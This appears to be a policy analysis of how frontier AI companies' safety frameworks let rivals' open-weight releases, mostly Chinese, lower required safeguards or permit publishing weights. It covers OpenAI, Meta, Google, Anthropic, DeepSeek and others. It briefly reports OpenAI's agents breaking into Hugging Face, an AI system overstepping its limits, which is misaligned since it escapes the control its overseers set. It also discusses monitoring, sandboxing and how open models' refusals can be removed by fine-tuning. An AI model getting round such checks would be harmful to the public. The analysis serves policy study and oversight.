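GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the rewrite a mixed review. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, they will be lowering their standards in response to a rival's policy change rather than a release. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews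 of these reports, which may help a little.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It appears not to have published a replacement by December 2026, so the April 2025 clause still applies. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the existing framework to designate a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time.

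OpenAI's changes in the meantime mostly concern models on its own computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes stricter isolation of test systems and monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented similar protections, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse after release. Very few of these protections would apply to a copy of the weights on somebody else's server.

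### Security of stored weights

Companies guard the weights of hosted models because a thief could run them without the developer's controls. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Google DeepMind recommends security levels for models with dangerous capabilities. The company says it may adjust these levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". An open-weight model has no such security, because anyone can download its weights. A Chinese open-weight release with the same capabilities would therefore meet the condition immediately.

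Google was earlier stricter about which models could serve as the reference. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum quoted a version that referred to widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September text, as Williams and colleagues quote it, no longer contains this requirement, so a model that had already contributed to a disaster could serve as the reference. But the revision also removed a line saying that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

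Google says it considers rivals because a security measure has limited social value unless the whole industry applies it. This argument is fairly strong for stored weights. If three companies hold equally capable models and one has poor security, a thief will target that company. If an equally capable model is free to download, most thieves have no reason to steal one, though some may want the guarded model for something it does better.

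Google's clause also allows lower security if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Of the six sets of excerpts, only Google's include the company's own open release as a reason for adjustment. This reason doesn't depend on a rival's model, and the excerpt gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

### Thresholds and final judgements

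Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, built the comparison with rival models into its thresholds, so it needed no separate exception for rivals' releases. Meta defined the thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model was critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". When two equally capable models are available, neither meets this definition, since the scenario could occur using the other. Under this wording, a critical model could stop being critical once a Chinese company released an equally capable one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

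Meta has since dropped this wording. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, which Meta published on 8 April 2026, presents a more rigorous successor, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Two models can both contribute substantially, so the existence of an equal rival no longer decides the result. Of the 2026 revisions, this one most weakens the link between Chinese releases and what a Western developer may publish.

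Meta's policy is still partly linked to other companies' releases. For each new model, Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and uses it to anticipate risks and decide which tests and protections are relevant. It also publishes the reference models' results next to its own. Its thresholds for weapons depend on how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning how much further someone gets with the model than without it. If Meta measured uplift from a baseline that included the newest Chinese models, its thresholds would again depend on a comparison with rivals' models.

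Amazon's framework of February 2025 is also unclear about whether other models count as existing tools. For both weapons and cyber attacks, its threshold depends on how much a model helps beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", with internet search given as an example. Williams and colleagues think that existing tools might include other models. The example suggests older technology, but the wording does not exclude a new open-weight model.

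When Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers the uplift over currently available tools, "including currently available open-weights models". This is one part of a broad assessment that also covers safeguards and conditions in society. Because Microsoft does not quantify the comparison, a rival's release might change its judgement a lot or not at all.

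OpenAI has a similar provision, separate from its clause on marginal risk and easier to overlook. Its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not repeat the conditions of the marginal-risk clause here, so a rival's release could influence the final judgement without OpenAI announcing that it had.

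OpenAI's thresholds themselves are harder for a rival's release to change. A model reaches High capability in biology if it provides more help than a novice could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and no later release can shift that baseline. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. OpenAI chose its categories by asking what was impossible with existing tools and without advanced AI, again giving 2021 as an example. It would therefore be a strained reading for a developer to argue that its model falls short of High because an earlier Chinese model had already removed those bottlenecks.

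OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, has no clause on adjusting safeguards to rivals. But its lowest tier for cyber attacks includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", while the next tier largely repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High. If downloadable models count as public resources, a model that only matched a Chinese one at High would fit both tiers. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so that framework's clause on marginal risk still applies alongside the new document.

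### If a Chinese model reached High capability

Suppose independent testers confirm that a new Chinese open-weight model has reached what OpenAI defines as High capability in cybersecurity. This means that, without much human help, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations. Suppose it also counts as dangerous under the other companies' different thresholds, and that each Western company has an equally capable model on its own servers. The table shows what each policy would let the Chinese release change, and what would still stand in the way of publishing the Western model's weights.

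| Policy | What the Chinese release changes | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | The Western model is no longer "uniquely enabling" and falls below critical | Meta's weighing of remaining risks and benefits |
| Meta, April 2026 | The comparison in Meta's report, and possibly the baseline for uplift | Validated safeguards, if the model substantially contributes to a threat scenario |
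| Amazon, February 2025 | The Western model may offer no material uplift | The threshold applies as before if "existing tools" exclude open models |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The measured uplift is smaller | A broad judgement with no stated limit |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The weights need less protection from theft | A judgement on the risks of releasing the model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Required safeguards may fall, with no minimum in the quoted clause | Acknowledging the total risk and pressing for regulation |
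| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards may fall | They must stay more protective than the Chinese developer's |

Meta's old definition, which no longer applies, would have made publication easiest. Microsoft and Amazon could probably justify a release if they counted the Chinese model in full. Google could argue that there was little point in guarding weights equivalent to ones already available to download, but it would still have to defend the release itself. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not explicitly bar a release, but it covered lower safeguards and did not mention publishing weights.

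Only OpenAI's condition appears to set a floor. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change that calls for a new assessment. It lists three claims that a company might make about its protection against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to bypass the refusals, monitoring catches abuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these claims holds once the weights are published. OpenAI also requires strong security for the weights of models at High capability, which makes no sense for weights that it has given away.

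For hosted models, however, the condition is almost too easy to meet. If the Chinese model's safeguards can be removed with a little fine-tuning, practically any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective. OpenAI could switch off most of its cyber filters, keep the power to close accounts, and still meet the condition. Only the requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully would then constrain it.

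For published weights, whether OpenAI may use the clause depends on how one measures protection. If the test is whether a determined attacker can remove the safeguards, both models fail, so OpenAI's safeguards are no more protective than its rival's and it may not use the clause to publish. If the test is how much removal costs, OpenAI could qualify by any margin, because the clause sets no minimum. For example, its safeguards would be more protective if removing the refusals took $2,000 in computing time, compared with $200 for the Chinese model, although a criminal gang with $2,000 could remove them from either.

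A safeguard that lasted after download would be a better basis for the claim. OpenAI might leave dangerous material out of the training data, or develop training that resists later changes. But if this kept an attacker's version below High, the model would pass the absolute test, as OpenAI concluded gpt-oss had, and OpenAI would not need the clause. The clause matters only if an attacker's version would still be at High. In that case, the literal reading, which forbids publication, seems right, given that OpenAI says the condition is there to avoid a race to the bottom.

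The condition limits such a race somewhat. If every Western company had to remain a little more protective than the least protective rival, their changes would not lower the minimum, but all of them could drift down to just above it. The Safety Advisory Group could also reach a favourable judgement without invoking the clause, by giving heavy weight to the baseline risk. It would still have to be confident that safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which would be hard if anyone could delete them.

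### The companies' reasons and the three checks

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify their clauses by arguing that their own restraint would have little effect. OpenAI says that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive, since a company may fairly ask why it should pay for protections that make nobody safer. They suspect that competition also matters, although no company says so openly in its framework. Safeguards cost money and delay products, but they can also be an advantage, because a good safety record may attract customers and staff and makes it easier to comply with new regulation.

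Their main reply is that a company can seldom know whether its justification is true. The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explains how companies carry out these checks.

Companies struggle to assess capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution, without having determined whether the model definitely needed them. It said that evaluations are inherently difficult and take longer as a model gets close to a threshold. If a company applied the same caution to a rival's model, it would assume that the model was over the threshold, which would give it a reason to relax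 its own safeguards rather than tighten them.

A rival's safeguards are hard to judge for other reasons too. A company may keep its protections confidential, and some of them, such as measures taken before release, don't show in the model's behaviour. Two developers can also reach equally good results by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. A company that misjudges a rival's safeguards will probably underrate them, especially when doing so would save it money.

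Open weights make both of these checks easier. Anyone can download the Chinese model, test it as often as they need and try to remove its refusals, whereas they can only probe a hosted rival from outside. A serious test still takes effort, and OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to apply malicious fine-tuning to the Chinese models in its gpt-oss comparison. But a confirmed High model with removable safeguards would be about the clearest case for applying OpenAI's clause.

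The check on total risk gets no easier. The company must decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, and which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, before causing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no figure for "meaningful" or "small". The company must then show that attackers know of the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues point out that moving from a hosted model to an open one can be relatively costly, so a criminal who already pays for a chatbot may never switch. If the chatbot's owner relaxes its filters because a Chinese model is available, this criminal gets help that they would not otherwise have had.

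Evidence of an open-weight rival's capability and missing safeguards is the easiest to collect, but it does not determine whether a company may safely follow with its own release.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as those against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model itself. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let companies judge security risks relative to open models. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks.

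It makes sense to distinguish security against theft from safeguards against misuse. Security is worth less when thieves can download an equally capable model, as Google also argues. Safeguards can still protect people in that case, because not every user will switch to the other model. In the hypothetical case, a company with an equally capable hosted model might have grounds in Europe for spending less on guarding its weights. It could not safely assume that it was also allowed to weaken its filters, let alone publish the weights, which would remove the safety mitigations too.

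Appendix 2.2 of the Code also has a provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. OpenAI cites it in deciding when to update safety reports on models it has already assessed, rather than in deciding what to release. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It need not do so if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the appendix. METR (2025), a template for safety frameworks drawn mainly from the Code, also lists "similarly safe or safer models" as part of the risk assessment process.

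The wording also differs from a relative rule such as c ≤ C + d because it compares two models' safety rather than their capability. A Chinese model at High capability whose refusals anyone can remove would be a poor reference for such a claim, because being as safe as that model would not make another model safe. The French rule for tramways similarly requires builders to choose a reference system with a good operating record.

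OpenAI's new framework also sets a lower bar for harm than its old one, the Preparedness Framework. For the purposes of Californian and EU law, the new framework covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, whereas the old one sets the thresholds at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further mitigation if residual risk exceeds the acceptable level. The new framework might therefore still rule out a release that OpenAI could defend under the marginal-risk clause because it made the larger catastrophes no more likely.

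## What the releases of 2025 and 2026 show

Several company policies let a rival's release change what a developer may publish. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because they see only what a company publishes. A release shows that the company's rules permit a model that strong, but they may also have permitted a stronger one that the company chose not to publish.

Western developers' open-weight models have become more capable since OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model much larger than gpt-oss-120b, for programming and other long tasks (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

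The table lists leading open-weight releases, with Western ones in bold. Some notes draw on tests by the US standards agency NIST and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Weights available | Model and developer | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | The May update, R1-0528, was OpenAI's first reference model for gpt-oss |
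| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot), Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | OpenAI added both to its comparison |
| 5 August 2025 | **gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI)** | OpenAI judged the larger one below High even after malicious fine-tuning |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Averaged 11 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack |
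| End of July 2026, as announced | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Averaged 17 steps in the same attack, according to NIST |
| August 2026 | **Muse Glimmer (Meta)** | About 30 billion parameters; runs on a good home computer |
| End of August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability |
| 15 October 2026 | **Muse Spark Open (Meta)** | 816 billion parameters; runs on two linked desktop computers |

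Each Western release came within three months of a strong Chinese one. This is weak evidence that the Chinese releases caused the Western ones, because by mid-2026 Chinese companies were publishing so often that a Western release on almost any date would have come soon after a Chinese one.

### How OpenAI and Meta justified their releases

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss combined an absolute test with a comparison against three Chinese models. The absolute test alone would most likely have permitted the release. In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had relied on "a moving target". They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

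Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means it trained the model to imitate a larger one, Muse Spark. According to its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer is outside the scope of Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk as moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, and loss of control.

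Meta inferred Glimmer's rating for cyber attacks and loss of control from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model with the same rating. This inference is sound only if Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 without counting the protections of a hosted service, because Glimmer is open-weight and its users can run it without them.

Meta compared Glimmer with Kimi K3 on six chemistry and biology tests, and Glimmer scored lower on all of them, by between 1.7 and 17.4 percentage points. Meta also found Glimmer roughly level with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. It concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats", partly because larger open models were strictly more capable.

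Kimi K3 is a poor reference model for Glimmer because it needs a large server, whereas a compressed version of Glimmer takes up less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a single consumer graphics card. For the many people who can run Glimmer at home but not Kimi K3, models of Glimmer's size are a better baseline. Chinese releases hardly mattered among those models. Gemma 4 beat Qwen3.6 on all six tests, so Meta could have made the same comparison with Google's model alone.

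Glimmer scored below Gemma 4 on four of the six tests and above it on two. Its clearest lead, 4.4 points, was on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's models had been weak at this skill, so a lead here may matter more than one on a test of textbook knowledge. OpenAI used its own version of ProtocolQA for gpt-oss, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

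In addition to making the comparison, Meta tested Glimmer on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and again rated the risk moderate or lower. But Meta mentions no malicious fine-tuning in the card, so its results are less informative than OpenAI's about what a determined attacker could turn the model into.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is the more important case because it is much more capable. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes it as an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. When Meta (2026) evaluated the previous version, 1.1, in July 2026, it could not rule out that the model would reach the high-risk threshold without safeguards, both in chemistry and biology and in cybersecurity. Meta added several layers of protection, which it said reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, and then released version 1.1 without its weights.

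Three months later Meta published the weights of version 1.2. If 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, as one would expect, Meta needed a reason to think the weights were safe without the protections of a hosted service. Better tests might have shown that 1.2 was below the threshold after all. Meta might have relied on the extra safety training it gave the open version, although users can usually undo such training. PyTorch announced tools for further training the model on the day it was released. Or Meta might have reasoned that Chinese models already offered the same abilities.

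In its announcement, Meta says that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It names no rival in its remarks on safety, refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report. The announcement therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that Chinese models determined Meta's decision about the release.

One earlier hint of relative reasoning came in April 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta wanted to ensure its open versions "don't add new levels of safety risk" before releasing them. That could mean that they add no risk beyond what existing models pose, or that they don't reach a higher risk level in Meta's own framework.

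### How far open models trail closed ones

Under a moving baseline, developers may publish more as the best open models get closer to the best closed ones. AISI measured this gap in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also let them attack simulated company networks. For an open model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

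SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, assessed the same model on a wider range of abilities.

| Test | Open model | Closed models used for comparison | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
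| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| SaferAI, hacking and biology | GLM-5.2 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | "A few months" |

Suppose the best open model always trails the best closed model by L months. If F(t) is the level of the best closed model at time t, then the level of the best open model is C(t) = F(t − L). Under a relative rule with no tolerance, a Western developer may then publish any model no better than the best closed model of L months ago. The rule therefore only imposes a waiting period and doesn't limit how dangerous a published model can be.

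Open models' lag behind closed ones has been getting shorter. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two newer ones. On AISI's tests, open models therefore improved faster than closed ones over the period.

AISI tested only hacking and used few simulated networks. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best out of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given an estimate of four to eight months, based on outside data. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

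Open models are also more useful to attackers than the capability gap suggests. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both research and weapons, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. An attacker might therefore get more from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger hosted model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open models, but noted that anyone running it on their own machine can bypass its safeguards.

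GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use than Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Whether an open model has reached High

None of these tests found that an open model had reached a Western company's High threshold. A model can be only four months behind the best closed models and still be below that threshold.

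AISI's comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest. OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity at its February 2026 launch, but as a precaution. Models with similar scores on short tasks may also differ in their ability to carry out whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved nothing in two sets of longer challenges. In one set, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but not the remaining steps.

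Kimi K3 went further and completed the simulated network attack at least once, TechInformed reported. The agencies that tested it judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. These are weaker targets than the reasonably well-defended ones in OpenAI's definition of High.

GLM-5.3 may be a stronger candidate, because its developer, Z.ai, was worried about its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, then released them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's warning is a good reason to test the model against OpenAI's threshold, though it cannot replace the test.

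Muse Spark Open is the Western open model most in doubt. But Meta's statement that it "cannot rule out" high risk was about version 1.1 and used Meta's own high-risk threshold, not OpenAI's.

### Competition for users

Relative safety rules are one possible reason why Western companies publish stronger models. Competition is another, and there is more evidence for it. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. US companies had turned to Chinese models to cut their AI bills, and Meta was offering Muse Spark as a cheaper alternative to its American rivals, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight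 AI Push* predicts that the open version will appeal to companies that want an American model they can run themselves.

Meta also had reasons to publish weights before Chinese models were strong. It launched its open Llama models in February 2023, and according to Fortune (2026), they gave Meta influence over the industry even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

Meta's later decisions about openness do not closely follow the Chinese baseline. In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek R1, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Over the following year, Meta mixed open and closed releases. If a rising Chinese baseline had been enough to make Meta publish more, Meta should have become more open in that period. However, Zuckerberg was writing about future superintelligence, so his caution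 may not have applied to the models Meta had at the time.

By August 2026 Meta was again arguing for open weights. In an essay described in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. This argument does not depend on Chinese releases. It also suits Meta, which is trying to take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

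### The argument over prohibiting open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models strengthen defence, increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws. They also wrote that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use.

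This last argument resembles the ratchet. If defenders must always have open models as good as the attackers', each stronger Chinese release is a reason to publish another Western model, which attackers can also use. The argument is weaker for publishing a model better than those attackers already have, because a developer could give vetted defenders access without publishing the weights.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both men's companies sell access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, so each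 side's position also suits its business.

The computer scientist Ion Stoica applies the marginal argument to American developers as a group. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting these developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for American models no better than the Chinese ones, but it does not cover a model that is easier to run, stronger at one crucial task or better than anything already available.

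Semafor reported that the US government has also threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Sanctions might stop American businesses from using Chinese models and increase demand for American ones, but they would not remove the copies that attackers already have. An American developer could then face less Chinese competition at home while its measure of marginal risk stayed the same.

### General technical progress

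Some of the rise would probably have happened without safety rules or competition from China, because developers everywhere are learning to build the same abilities into smaller models. In Unsloth's copy of the Glimmer card, three models of about 30 billion parameters, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, score within about two points of each other on a test of graduate-level science questions. A company that published a 30-billion-parameter model every year would publish a more capable one each time, even if it ignored what others released.

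Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If the claim is right, closed American models helped improve the openly available models, which could make it easier for other American companies to publish their own weights. Withholding Western weights would not have prevented such training, because anyone with access to a hosted model can collect its outputs.

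### Closed models and unused permission

The strongest Western models remain closed. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. In September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and had not decided whether to publish its weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The relative rule c ≤ C + d does not allow a company to publish a model far better than the best open one. The leading US models did much better than Kimi K3 in the simulated attack, so the rule predicts that they would stay closed, and the fact that they did is not evidence against the ratchet. It is also consistent with an absolute rule or a simple wish to charge for access.

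Since June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has been about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an older closed model, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, another. Under a rule based only on these comparisons, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish those two models, but they have kept them closed. Raising the limit on what companies may publish is therefore not enough to make them publish, so the fact that these models are still closed does not show that the limit has stayed the same.

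Competition explains why Meta wanted to publish Muse Spark Open, and technical progress explains how it could build such a model, but neither explains why its safety staff approved the release. The Chinese models may have influenced only that approval, which is the hardest step for outsiders to observe.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The clearest evidence would be a company testing a model, deciding not to publish it because it is too far ahead of other open models, and then publishing the same weights after a Chinese company catches up. Competition might still explain why the company wanted to publish, but only the relative rule would explain why its safety decision changed. The gpt-oss assessment partly fits this pattern. OpenAI relied on two Chinese models that appeared during the assessment, but it had not first decided against publishing.

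Other situations would also lead to different results depending on which explanation is strongest:

| Situation | Relative safety rule | Competition | General progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights | Western open models level off near the last Chinese level | Western companies publish less, or move ahead to win the customers | Western open models keep improving |
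| Chinese open models improve sharply in biology but not in programming | Western developers take less care to remove biological knowledge | Little changes, since few customers choose a model for this | Little changes |
| A Western company has a model better than any open one but below its own absolute threshold | It keeps the model closed | It publishes if that would win users | It publishes after its usual delay |

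The explanations overlap in practice. Western companies following a relative rule with a tolerance above zero could keep raising the level slowly after Chinese releases stopped. A company might also publish less because of new laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some duties, but The Next Web notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

DeepSeek's policy on withholding the weights of its most advanced models could create the first of these situations. It would be a useful test only if Moonshot, Z.ai and other capable developers also withheld theirs.

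## DeepSeek's release tiers and influence in both directions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models might cause. DeepSeek now decides how closely to examine a model before publishing its weights by comparing it with other developers' models. In 2025 OpenAI used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as a reference model for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek may now use Western models as references for its own.

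### The three tiers

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares an unreleased model with the strongest open-weight model and with the closed frontier, the most capable models that companies offer only through services they control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article for the financial news service Yicai, describes the resulting tiers.

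| Tier | Level in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict mitigation and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, a written internal record and the committee's approval |

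DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area rather than by its overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre at most things can therefore still be at L3 for hacking. Inc. Russia reports that matching the best closed models in one dangerous area triggers the strictest conditions. If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, it may delay releasing the weights, release another version of the model instead or limit some of the model's abilities.

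ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* notes that DeepSeek must also consider a staged release at L2. It might, for example, let a few security companies use the model first. That would give defenders some time, but publishing the weights at the last stage would be as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

DeepSeek decides whether to release a model's weights separately from whether to offer access through its website or its API, which lets other programs use the model. Approving a model for hosted access does not approve its weights for download (Exame, 2026), so DeepSeek could sell access to a model while withholding its weights. For every model it intends to publish, it also runs tests without service-level safeguards, such as filters on a hosted chatbot.

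This precaution is sensible but less demanding than malicious fine-tuning, because it leaves in place any refusals DeepSeek trained into the model. DeepSeek also argues that risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting where it runs, so a model able to deceive people is different from one inclined to do so. That distinction is useful for a hosted model, but someone who downloads the weights chooses the resources and the setting, and can train the model to behave differently.

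### The red lines and the ethics committee

The tier boundaries depend on other developers' models, so only the policy's red lines, which need not depend on them, could hold risk at a fixed level. According to a Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion.

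Expert judgement can change, and DeepSeek intends the whole framework to evolve. Some revision would be welcome, since early estimates of such risks are probably poor. But in two years, experts may find a dangerous ability more acceptable simply because models with that ability have been available to download for a year without a disaster, in which case the red line would follow the baseline after all.

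The protection also depends on how precisely DeepSeek defines each red line. Suppose a red line ruled out "substantial help" with an attack on a power grid. One evaluator might count only carrying out the whole attack as substantial help, while another might count writing a single working component. A model that could write a component but not carry out the attack would pass with the first evaluator and fail with the second. A stated success rate on a named test would leave less room for disagreement.

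To show a margin, DeepSeek must also estimate residual risk, the risk left after its mitigations. If it counted only the risk the new model adds beyond that of models already available, even the red line would be relative to those models.

The ethics committee, which supervises all this, has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. So the people who decide whether a release is safe are colleagues of those who built the model, and some of them work on products that may benefit from it.

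Liu questions whether AI companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. That conflict is easy to foresee for DeepSeek. Inc. Russia counts openly available models among DeepSeek's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that customers who need to keep data on their own servers could switch to Alibaba or Moonshot.

### How a model can change tier

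In this invented example, DeepSeek has an unreleased model that scores 82 for hacking. The strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80, and DeepSeek's red line corresponds to a score of 75. The unreleased model is at L3 and above the red line, so DeepSeek is not allowed to publish its weights.

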